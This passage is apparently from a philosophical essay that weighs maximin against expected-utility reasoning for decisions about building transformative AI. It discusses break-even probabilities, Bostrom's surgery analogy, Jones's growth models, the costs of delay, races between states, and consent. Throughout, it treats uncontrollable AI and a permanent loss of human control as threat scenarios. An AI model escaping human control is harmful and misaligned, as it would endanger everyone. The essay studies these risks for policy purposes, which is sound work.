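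Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Both groups worked with the actual shuttle, yet their figures differed by a factor of a thousand. Someone willing to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would have launched if they relied on the managers' figure, but not if they relied on the engineers'.

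### No probabilities, a wide range or usable estimates?

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that no probabilities are available for catastrophes of this kind, including our "subjection to robots". They say that to describe such catastrophes in terms of probabilities is "to mislead ourselves and others". Phillips-Robins (2022) quotes them in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* and argues that their position is incoherent in practical policymaking. People who say they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still go to work, which they would not do unless they thought the probability negligible. Officials can't avoid deciding either, because doing nothing about a technology is also a decision.

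This is a good argument against using ignorance as an excuse for inaction, but it shows less about probabilities than Phillips-Robins suggests. As with Harsanyi's election bets, a choice reveals at most a limit on the probability the chooser has in mind. An official who permits a new AI system when her break-even probability is 1 per cent may think the risk is 0.9 per cent or one in a billion, or she may have used a rule that needs no single probability.

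The evidence excludes some probabilities, which is a more convincing reason to reject complete ignorance. The METR reviews make it hard to believe that the models of July 2026 carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. A long-run risk of one in a billion is also very hard to defend, because many well-informed researchers see a serious danger. The expert panel gave higher forecasts for faster progress and longer periods, as we would expect if its members know something about the mechanisms.

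Treating 5 or 10 per cent as a usable estimate is too confident, for the reasons already given about wording, respondents and disagreement. A wide range seems better. For the long-run risk from transformative AI, 1 to 50 per cent is a reasonable illustration, though one could defend a lower minimum or a higher maximum. Rawls's probability condition then holds in part, because knowledge of the likelihoods is very insecure but not impossible. In 2001 Rawls required only that the condition be partly fulfilled.

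What follows for a decision depends on where the break-even probability lies. The table assumes that refusing is safe.

| Break-even probability | Gain compared with the loss | Expected utility, for probabilities from 1 to 50 per cent | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About a ten-millionth | Refuse at every probability | Refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | About a thousandth | Refuse at every probability | Refuse |
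| 10 per cent | One ninth | Refuse above 10 per cent, accept below | Refuse |
| 60 per cent | One and a half times | Accept at every probability | Refuse |

In the first two rows, the chooser doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2 per cent or 40 to decide what to do, because even 2 per cent is too high. She doesn't need to know the probability in the last row either, because the gain is so large that every probability in the range is acceptable. There, maximin has the fault Harsanyi originally objected to, since it refuses a risk that is worth taking on any estimate the chooser considers reasonable.

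Only the third row has a range that extends both above and below the break-even point. At a break-even probability of 10 per cent, someone who used the 2023 survey's median of 5 per cent would accept the risk, and someone who used its mean of 16.2 per cent would refuse it, although both figures summarise the same 1,321 answers. Someone who followed Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, judging each option by the least favourable probability in the range, would also refuse it.

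This creates a problem for anyone who wants to use Rawls's conditions to defend maximin for AI. If the range of probabilities starts at 1 per cent, it includes the break-even probability only when the gain is more than about a hundredth of the loss. Rawls's other two conditions are likely to put the break-even probability below the whole range, and people who maximize expected utility would then refuse anyway. A larger gain can move the break-even probability into the range, so that not knowing the probability of catastrophe matters, but it also makes it harder to claim that people care very little about what they would give up.

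## Would forgoing or delaying transformative AI cost little that people care about?

Cass Sunstein doubts that people would lose little by forgoing or delaying transformative AI. He writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. If he is right, AI fails Rawls's small-gains condition. Sunstein thought rapid cuts in carbon emissions failed it too.

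A gain can be "small" in two senses. Rawls's 1971 wording is about how much people care for gains above the minimum, while the break-even probability depends on how large the gain is relative to the loss. If everyone could die, a gain that saved millions of people might still be comparatively small. The size of the gain also depends on what a society does instead of building transformative AI now. It could give up the technology permanently, build it some years later, or build only narrower systems, such as AI for drug discovery.

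### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today would lose a great deal if humanity gave up AI for ever. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a heart patient's choice about bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill him if he does nothing. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical advances in medicine nearly everyone alive today will be dead within several decades.

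His simplest calculation needs two numbers. People now have about 40 years left on average, which is a life expectancy at birth of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, so people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. If *p* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

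(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *p* is below about 97 per cent.

This is a break-even probability, with years of life in place of utility. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the probability is 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent. It is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. It is high only because the assumed gain is 34 times the loss. If superintelligence added 20 years, the same calculation would give 33 per cent.

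Bostrom gives formulas for two other adjustments. The first makes each extra year worth less than the one before by raising the number of years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. The second discounts later years by 3 per cent a year, for people who care less about the distant future. The table applies both to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption about 1,400 further years of life | Break-even probability |
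|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97 per cent |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 93 per cent |
| Later years count for less | 44 per cent |
| Both adjustments | 35 per cent |

Even the last figure is more than twice the mean estimate of 16.2 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The break-even probability would fall to 1 per cent only if 1,400 years were worth just about 1 per cent more than 40 years.

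Some people value life roughly this way. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit. This is the small-gains condition applied to lifespan. Someone who holds this view might still want the years before seventy to be better. She should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if superintelligence doubled the quality of those years, and up to just under 5 per cent if it made them 5 per cent better.

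Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which successful AI might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have left, but not that they would risk it for another thousand years.

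### People without a satisfactory minimum

The surgery comparison raises a difficulty for Rawls that does not depend on a lifespan of 1,400 years. In its 2001 wording, the small-gains condition requires that the outcome guaranteed by maximin be quite satisfactory. For a patient with a year to live, forgoing AI guarantees at best another year of illness. Someone who can't feed her children has no satisfactory minimum either. Both have good reason to care about gains above what they have now.

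Bostrom also argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, favours an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them would die waiting for better odds. If each person's yearly risk of death stays constant, someone with a life expectancy of 2 more years has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving a five-year delay, compared with about 92 per cent for someone with a life expectancy of 60 more years.

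A Rawlsian could find this awkward. Concern for the worst-off gives a reason to accept some risk, but the maximin rule, applied to humanity as a whole, rules out any launch that might end in extinction, provided that not launching is safe.

The argument assumes the benefits would reach the people who need them most. Bostrom mentions that the country or people who build superintelligence might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions aside. If a poor person has only a 10 per cent chance of receiving the new medicine and otherwise lives for 40 more years, her break-even probability falls from 97 to 77 per cent. The assumption matters more if AI that went well for its owners could leave her worse off than she is today.

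### Häggström and other critics

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. A failed launch would also prevent all later generations from existing, and many people care about that. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves the interests of possible future people for later work.

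Counting future people makes a much stronger case for delaying AI than for giving it up. If humanity could last another million years, future generations would lose two years of AI's benefits if it launched two years later, but they would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Giving up AI for ever, though, would deprive all of them of its benefits.

Häggström also objects that the analysis replaces people's actual preferences with a measure of their well-being. He guesses, without survey evidence, that ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and would not answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. If he is right, many people already regard their lives as good enough for the small-gains condition to hold, or regard extinction as far worse than the loss of their own remaining years.

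Häggström's third objection is that a heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This seems the most serious flaw in the surgery comparison. A delay could also be imposed on dying patients without their consent, but people usually need stronger permission to endanger others than to leave them without a rescue.

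Other critics point to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom represent the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each also passes the simple calculation, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch. One can reply that deliberately killing most people to benefit the rest is wrong for reasons that don't apply to a gamble everyone shares. Even so, the example shows that raising average life expectancy is not enough to make a policy acceptable.

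Bostrom agrees that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the person-affecting restriction a kind of deniability clause, which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that others draw from the paper. The complaint has some force, because the paper also recommends moving quickly towards very capable AI and then perhaps pausing before its full release, under the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the calculation is still useful for showing that people now living could lose a great deal if nobody ever built superintelligence, whatever else ought to influence the decision.

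### When more consumption adds little

Wealth and health behave very differently in the economist Charles Jones's model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that successful AI would raise the growth of consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and that adopting it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If extinction has a utility of zero, society should adopt AI when the risk is below

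1 − (total utility without AI)/(total utility with successful AI).

This is the break-even probability again. It depends on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to utility, which Jones describes with a standard formula:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ).

Here *c* is yearly consumption, with the American average set at 1. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster, and when γ is above 1, utility stays below *ū* however rich people become. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year, based on typical American estimates of the value of a life. This makes the utility of average consumption 6 in every row of the table.

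| γ | Highest possible utility | Acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth | Acceptable risk for unlimited consumption at once | Acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

In the second row, an average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, an immediate jump to the ceiling would justify a risk of 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The figure in the table is half that, because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling without the risk.

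This is the small-gains condition in mathematical form, and its curve is much like the one Rawls drew in 2001. People on the flat part of the curve would risk very little for more consumption. Economists usually assume that γ is at least 1. If it were 1 or less, a society would accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption, which Jones finds unappealing.

The last column shows why the condition may still fail. Halving the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raise the acceptable risk to more than 25 per cent, even when γ is 3. The formula limits how good a year can be, but not how many years a person can enjoy. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree more than their headline figures suggest. Most people in rich countries could give up an AI that offered only wealth without losing much utility, but they would lose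 a lot by giving up one that offered much longer lives.

The level of extinction risk matters as much as the curvature of utility, γ. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how long to run a risky AI that produces growth of 10 per cent a year. If γ is 1 and each year carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a total risk of about one in three for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent and γ is still 1, it should never start. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

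Jones also points out that poorer people would accept greater risks. When γ is 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average, about $10,000 a year, has a utility of 3 out of a maximum of 7. Ignoring ordinary growth, she would accept a 57 per cent risk to reach the maximum immediately, compared with 14 per cent for the average American. Extra consumption therefore adds little utility only for people who are already well off.

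The model leaves out some reasons for caution. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although Jones notes that many people would find extinction worse. It also omits safety research and the option of waiting.

### What a delay costs

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, not whether to. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40 in his model), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p* the current risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

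*rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side is roughly the rate at which people who would have survived a launch today are dying. These are the best delays calculated from his formula:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1 per cent of itself a year | By 10 per cent a year | By 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
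| 20 per cent | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 per cent | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it needn't be long if progress is very fast. Even the best delay can leave a large risk. In the middle column, the best time to launch for anyone who waits is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, which many people would still consider intolerable.

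However, the model exaggerates how much people would lose from short delays. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The actual rate is roughly 0.75 per cent, since 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. The average person has 40 years left, but most people will die towards the end of that time. Using the actual death rate changes some of the model's answers. For example, launching at once would no longer be best for someone who faced a 50 per cent risk that fell by only 1 per cent of its current level each year.

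A two-year delay would therefore result in at most about 124 million more deaths, equal to 1.5 per cent of the people now living. The true number would be lower, because doctors could not give new treatments to everyone at launch. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points, it would prevent more deaths among people now living than it caused. The loss is small compared with extinction, but it is greater than the death toll of the Second World War, and nobody could say that people care very little about so many deaths.

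The economic cost of waiting looks easier to bear. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Houlden (2024) added the option of a pause to the earlier model, in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*. A correction to the code in August 2025 revealed cases in which it is best to pause.

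How much a delay would improve safety is very uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk that humans permanently lose control. In the alternative plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the original development path no more than a year late. Because computing power grows in the meantime, the company has spare capacity for further safety research. The risk falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

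That would be a good trade, but both risks follow from one research group's judgement that the danger at full speed is 75 per cent. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than 57 per cent of what Gan assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk below his limit of about 1 per cent without delaying development by more than a year. The one-year deadline exists because of rivals, whom the model leaves out. Gan also notes that slowing down does not reduce the danger of each step to a more capable model and prolongs the danger from models already in use. A delay therefore needs to produce safety research to be useful.

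Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful just after very capable AI exists and before its full release, when researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. He thinks a few months or years might be enough. He also warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. In his simple calculation, a 5 per cent chance of a permanent ban would deprive people now living of about 5 per cent of what a successful launch offers them, roughly three times what they would lose from the two-year delay itself. Supporters of a delay therefore need a credible way to end it.

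### Building only narrower systems

A society that built only specialised AI could still have some of AI's medical benefits. According to Bostrom, specialised systems might even produce treatments for ageing. He imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then postpone superintelligence for 50 years with the same risk of dying as in a wait of less than 10 years today, and most would live to benefit from it.

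Critics object that he treats this possibility as a variation on his model and never estimates its probability. The objection is fair, because "never launch" otherwise stands for a world in which medicine hardly improves. But narrower systems would have to extend lives a great deal to leave only a small gain for superintelligence to add. If they raised the average person's remaining life from 40 to 100 years, the break-even probability for superintelligence would fall only from 97 to 93 per cent. At 700 years it would be 50 per cent.

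Those figures again count every year equally. Narrower systems might give someone content with a healthy century nearly everything she wants from AI, and the small-gains condition would then hold for the rest. The condition also holds more easily for wealth, because when γ is 2 or more, even modest growth brings the average American close to the ceiling.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. The same delays would presumably slow some of superintelligence's benefits. Restricting development to specialised systems does not guarantee a safe minimum, because these systems can also be dangerous, for example if they help people make biological weapons.

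### Who has enough already?

A healthy thirty-year-old with a good income could reasonably say that her present life is quite satisfactory. She would probably survive a delay of several years, and more money would add little to her well-being. She therefore meets Rawls's condition as he worded it in 2001, but perhaps not as he worded it in 1971, because she might still care a great deal about living for centuries.

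How soon people want transformative AI depends on what they care about as well as on their age and income. An old man who has lived the life he wanted may refuse any gamble that endangers his grandchildren, and a young woman may want a faster launch because her father is dying. Bostrom expects such concerns for relatives to roughly cancel out. That seems doubtful when the danger is extinction, because the people who fear for humanity's future are not balanced by others who would benefit from its end.

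The small-gains condition fails for people who are dying if AI might save them, and a short delay can be as bad for them as giving up AI for ever. It also fails for the destitute, although narrower systems, or fairer institutions without new technology, might give them much of what they need. A rich country that refuses to share its present wealth with them has a weak claim to be taking risks with AI for their sake.

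A trustee of the kind Rawls imagined does not know whether her client is the healthy thirty-year-old or the patient with a year to live, so she can't justify a delay by saying that the client already has enough. She could justify it to the patient by showing that it would greatly reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, including the patient's children, but she would need at least a rough estimate of the probabilities to show this.

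## Does any choice about transformative AI have an acceptable worst outcome?

Under maximin, the benefits lost by going without AI hardly matter if restraint is the only way to rule out something far worse. Human extinction and a permanent loss of control to AI systems are grave enough for Rawls's grave-risk condition. But they must also be significantly below the guaranteeable level, so some option has to guarantee a tolerable outcome. Rawls's two principles give the parties in the original position such an option, but it is much less clear that anyone deciding about transformative AI has one.

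### The great downside dilemma

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, argues that some technologies leave a civilisation with two options. It can use the technology, which will either greatly improve life or destroy the civilisation, or it can struggle on without the technology. Baum compares this to Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and ill might accept if the money would pay for a cure. A society can therefore make the gamble less tempting by improving life in other ways, and Baum suggests cutting greenhouse gas emissions and helping the world's poor. In Rawls's terms, such improvements raise the guaranteeable level.

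One of Baum's historical cases is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this exceptionally unlikely, though they admitted in their report that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead. If cancelling the test would at worst have prolonged the war, maximin would have forbidden the test however small the chance of ignition. Harsanyi could have approved it, but only if that chance was extremely small, given what was at stake.

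Maximising an expected value can look reckless too. Suppose AI has a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 51 per cent chance of doubling the population with no decline in quality of life. The expected population rises by 2 per cent, and Baum asks whether humanity should launch the AI. Someone who cared only about expected population would say yes, and would accept the gamble every time it was offered. After ten rounds the expected population would be 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be about 1 in 840.

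In another of Baum's examples, AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but without AI humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else. Extinction is possible either way, so maximin gives no answer. Expected utility theory does give one, and Jones's formula for the acceptable risk needs only one more term, the probability *q* of extinction without AI. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes extinction, and let *A* and *N* be the values of survival with and without AI. If successful AI would remove the other dangers, building it is better when

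*p* < 1 − (1 − *q*)*N*/*A*.

If survival with AI is 5 per cent better than survival without it, the acceptable risk is 4.8 per cent when *q* is zero and 6.7 per cent when *q* is 2 per cent. An unrelated danger made no difference in the flight example because it was the same in both cities, but it matters here because only one option removes it.

### Three options and four states

A society can delay AI instead of giving it up, and the table adds this option. In the table, "extinction" also covers a permanent loss of human control. The first two columns are for cases with no rival and no other catastrophe.

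| | AI is controllable | AI is uncontrollable | AI is controllable, and another catastrophe strikes that only AI could prevent | AI is uncontrollable, and a rival builds it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build quickly | Large benefits soon | Extinction | Large benefits, and no catastrophe | Extinction |
| Delay | Large benefits later | Extinction, unless researchers solve the problem in time | Extinction, if the catastrophe comes first | Extinction |
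| Forgo | Life without the benefits | Life without the benefits | Extinction | Extinction |

Every row contains extinction, so maximin gives no reason to choose one option over another. It can rank the options only if we remove some columns or decide that some of these disasters are less bad than others.

If we set aside both the rival and the other catastrophe as unrealistic, forgoing AI is the only option that excludes extinction, so maximin selects it. Maximin does not select delay, because a delay that ends with building AI leaves some chance that the AI is uncontrollable. This is more restraint than many supporters of restraint want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will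 be safe and controllable. Scientists can reach a consensus without being certain, so a maximin chooser would want to keep the ban even after they reached one.

Setting aside the other catastrophe is hard to justify. Humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that they are unlikely to cause extinction in the next century. Nuclear war is harder to dismiss. Baum cites a risk analysis that puts its probability at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, or 10 to 63 per cent over a century. He thinks the resulting cold and famine could at worst kill everyone. It is far from obvious that AI would prevent such a war, and it might make one more likely. But a maximin chooser ignores how likely AI is to help, so the third column stays in the table if AI could help at all.

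The other approach is to rank the disasters. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Suppose the worst outcome of forgoing AI is a war that kills 99 per cent, and the worst outcome of building it is extinction. Maximin then implies that we should forgo AI, even if the chance of that war without AI were 50 per cent and the chance of extinction from AI were one in a billion. So Harsanyi's objection applies again once the ranking lets us use maximin to choose.

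Ranking outcomes can also count against restraint. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had, as an existential catastrophe. If stagnation were as bad as extinction, and humanity could not escape it without transformative AI, forgoing AI would be no better than building it in any column and worse in the first. But this judgement concerns humanity's unrealised potential, whereas Rawls asked which outcomes people could hardly accept. People whose technology never advanced much further might live as well as many do today.

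### Partying as if there were no tomorrow

Bostrom argues that if we applied maximin to such risks, we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", which he thinks is absurd. Humanity can never eliminate every danger of extinction, because a change in the structure of empty space, starting in some distant galaxy, could in principle destroy the Earth without warning. The worst case of every action is therefore imminent extinction, so the best action under maximin is the one that brings the most benefit before the end.

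If the time before extinction counts, maximin doesn't even treat the options as tied, because a party followed by extinction is slightly better than a year of safety research followed by extinction. Applied to AI, maximin would favour whichever policy gave people the most pleasant time before a disaster, and money spent on preventing the disaster would count against a policy. Bostrom's own rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In Baum's example it recommends the 50 per cent risk over the 60 per cent one. Treated as a strict rule, maxipok would have the faults of lexical priority, but Bostrom doesn't present it that way.

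One can reply that some outcomes would be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as one that could bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They start from the idea of a fate worse than death. In one study, most hospital patients with severe illness considered some conditions, such as being unable to get out of bed, worse than dying. A civilisation might face the equivalent if a superintelligence created huge numbers of workers able to feel pain because pain made them more efficient. If only some options could lead to such a future, the options' worst outcomes would no longer be equally bad, and maximin would favour preventing that future over partying.

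This answers Bostrom's remark, but it doesn't clearly favour restraint. Sotala and Gloor think that superintelligence could prevent astronomical suffering as well as cause it. Without superintelligence, competition might push a technologically advanced society towards misery that nobody wanted, or cruel people might use new technology to torture others indefinitely. So every row again includes terrible futures, unless someone can show that they are possible only with AI.

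The reply also has a disturbing consequence. If a hellish future is worse than extinction, maximin would choose an option that was certain to end humanity painlessly over any option with even a tiny chance of such a future, because the first has the better worst outcome.

### Who is choosing?

A single company cannot stop a rival from building AI anyway, but governments acting together might be able to. So whether restraint has an acceptable worst outcome depends partly on who is choosing.

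A company is the least able to secure an acceptable worst outcome. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay if necessary when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing highly capable models, and only while it believes that its lead is significant. It makes a similar promise for the case where all relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, another reason for the change was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that its models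 had become dangerous.

The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but it is not a maximin argument. Extinction is possible whether or not the company pauses, so the argument depends on which choice makes extinction less likely. It is also convenient for a business that wants to continue, and several companies could each use it to justify not pausing. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against superintelligence, rejects a premise of many such arguments, that a careful developer makes extinction much less likely by staying in the lead. It holds that if any group builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods, the most likely outcome is human extinction.

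A single state faces a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who warns that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They model two states that can each race or pause to make their systems safe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on expert surveys, and that a winner who paused has none. Their formulas give these results for two equally capable states that are fairly certain about what winning requires.

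| | Chance of losing control of AI | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 15 per cent | 50 per cent each |
| One pauses | About 12 per cent | 18 per cent for the state that pauses |
| Both pause | 0 | 50 per cent each |

A state that pauses alone removes less than a fifth of the danger. The worst outcome is still possible, so maximin gives the state no reason to pause. If both states pause, the worst outcome is losing the race without a disaster, so pausing together is the right choice under maximin.

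Expected utility theory can be more cautious than maximin here. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and an uncontrolled AI is worth −*C*. When *C* is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each should do what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. Many people would say that extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A state that agreed would pause alone to reduce the risk by less than 3 percentage points, while a maximin chooser would have no reason to pause.

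These thresholds depend on generous assumptions. A real pause would not remove all the danger, and in the model each state decides only once and cannot check whether the other has kept its word. But the model shows why a government might reasonably refuse to stop alone and still want an agreement.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, compares several courses the world could take and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them. Governments are far from doing this. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions made with AI,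 but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Even a successful agreement could have a bad worst outcome. A permanent ban might need a world authority strong enough to stop anyone from breaking it, and that authority could become a tyranny. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* makes a related objection to Bostrom's rule, arguing that a strong world government might reduce existential risk and still make the future worse. States acting together can come closest to satisfying the grave-risk condition, but only if they can enforce a ban without risking the kind of oppression Rawls wanted to rule out.

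### A risk imposed on everyone

Harsanyi's passenger risks her own life for her own career, but a developer who builds an uncontrollable AI risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who wanted no part in it. This difference gives people a strong complaint against the developer, and it might seem to justify maximin.

But maximin can reject a risk even when everyone exposed to it has consented. Suppose everyone alive agreed, with full information, to a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in return for a cure for most diseases. None of them could complain that someone had imposed the risk on them. If forgoing the cure were safe, a maximin chooser would still refuse, because extinction would still be the worst outcome. Under maximin, the passenger would also stay at home, even though the risk is entirely her own. So maximin doesn't measure whatever is wrong with gambling with other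 people's lives.

A direct rule would forbid imposing any risk of death on people who have not agreed to it. This has the same problem as maximin. Aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses, and airlines do not ask permission from everyone who lives under their routes. Under this rule, the passenger could accept the risk for herself, but the airline would still have to cancel the flight.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a less demanding standard, under which the goals of AI systems should be justifiable to everyone affected on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. We can apply this standard to the decision to build such systems. Suppose a healthy woman's break-even probability of disaster is 0.1 per cent and a dying man's is 10 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent, she has a reason to object to building AI and he has a reason to object to delaying it. If the risk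 is 0.01 per cent, neither has a reason to object to building it.

If every reasonable person has a veto, the highest acceptable risk is the lowest break-even probability among them. That could be very low, but it is above zero as long as each person expects some benefit and would accept a small enough risk to get it. This rule would be extremely cautious without violating continuity. Unlike maximin, it would also require developers to share the benefits widely or compensate people who would otherwise get none, because a person who expects no benefit from AI has no reason to accept any risk from it.

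Giving the most cautious person a veto is hard on the dying man, who might lose his only chance of a cure because she won't accept a 1 in 500 risk. It seems fairer to compare her objection to building AI with his objection to delay. Hers has extra weight, since building AI would endanger her and delay would only fail to rescue him. But if that weight were unlimited, we would return to the rule that would ground the airline. Comparing the objections therefore requires at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

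*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI. It bases this obligation on the right to life, which it treats as the core right from which the others derive. States that recognise this right allow cars and aircraft but regulate them. The right therefore supports strict precautions against AI more clearly than it supports a ban on every system that might conceivably cause a disaster.

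Actual consent is harder to establish. The worldwide majority that Häggström asks for would at least give people outside the AI companies a say. According to a Future of Life Institute poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of Americans think that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests that developers do not have the public's permission to go ahead before then. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population, and we can't infer from the finding how small a remaining risk they would accept. Polls also can't include future generations, on whose behalf Rawls was especially cautious.

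A company could correctly estimate that the risk is below the break-even probability for humanity as a whole and still have no right to make the decision alone. It can use Harsanyi's rule to judge whether the gamble is a good one, but not whether other people have authorised it to risk their lives.
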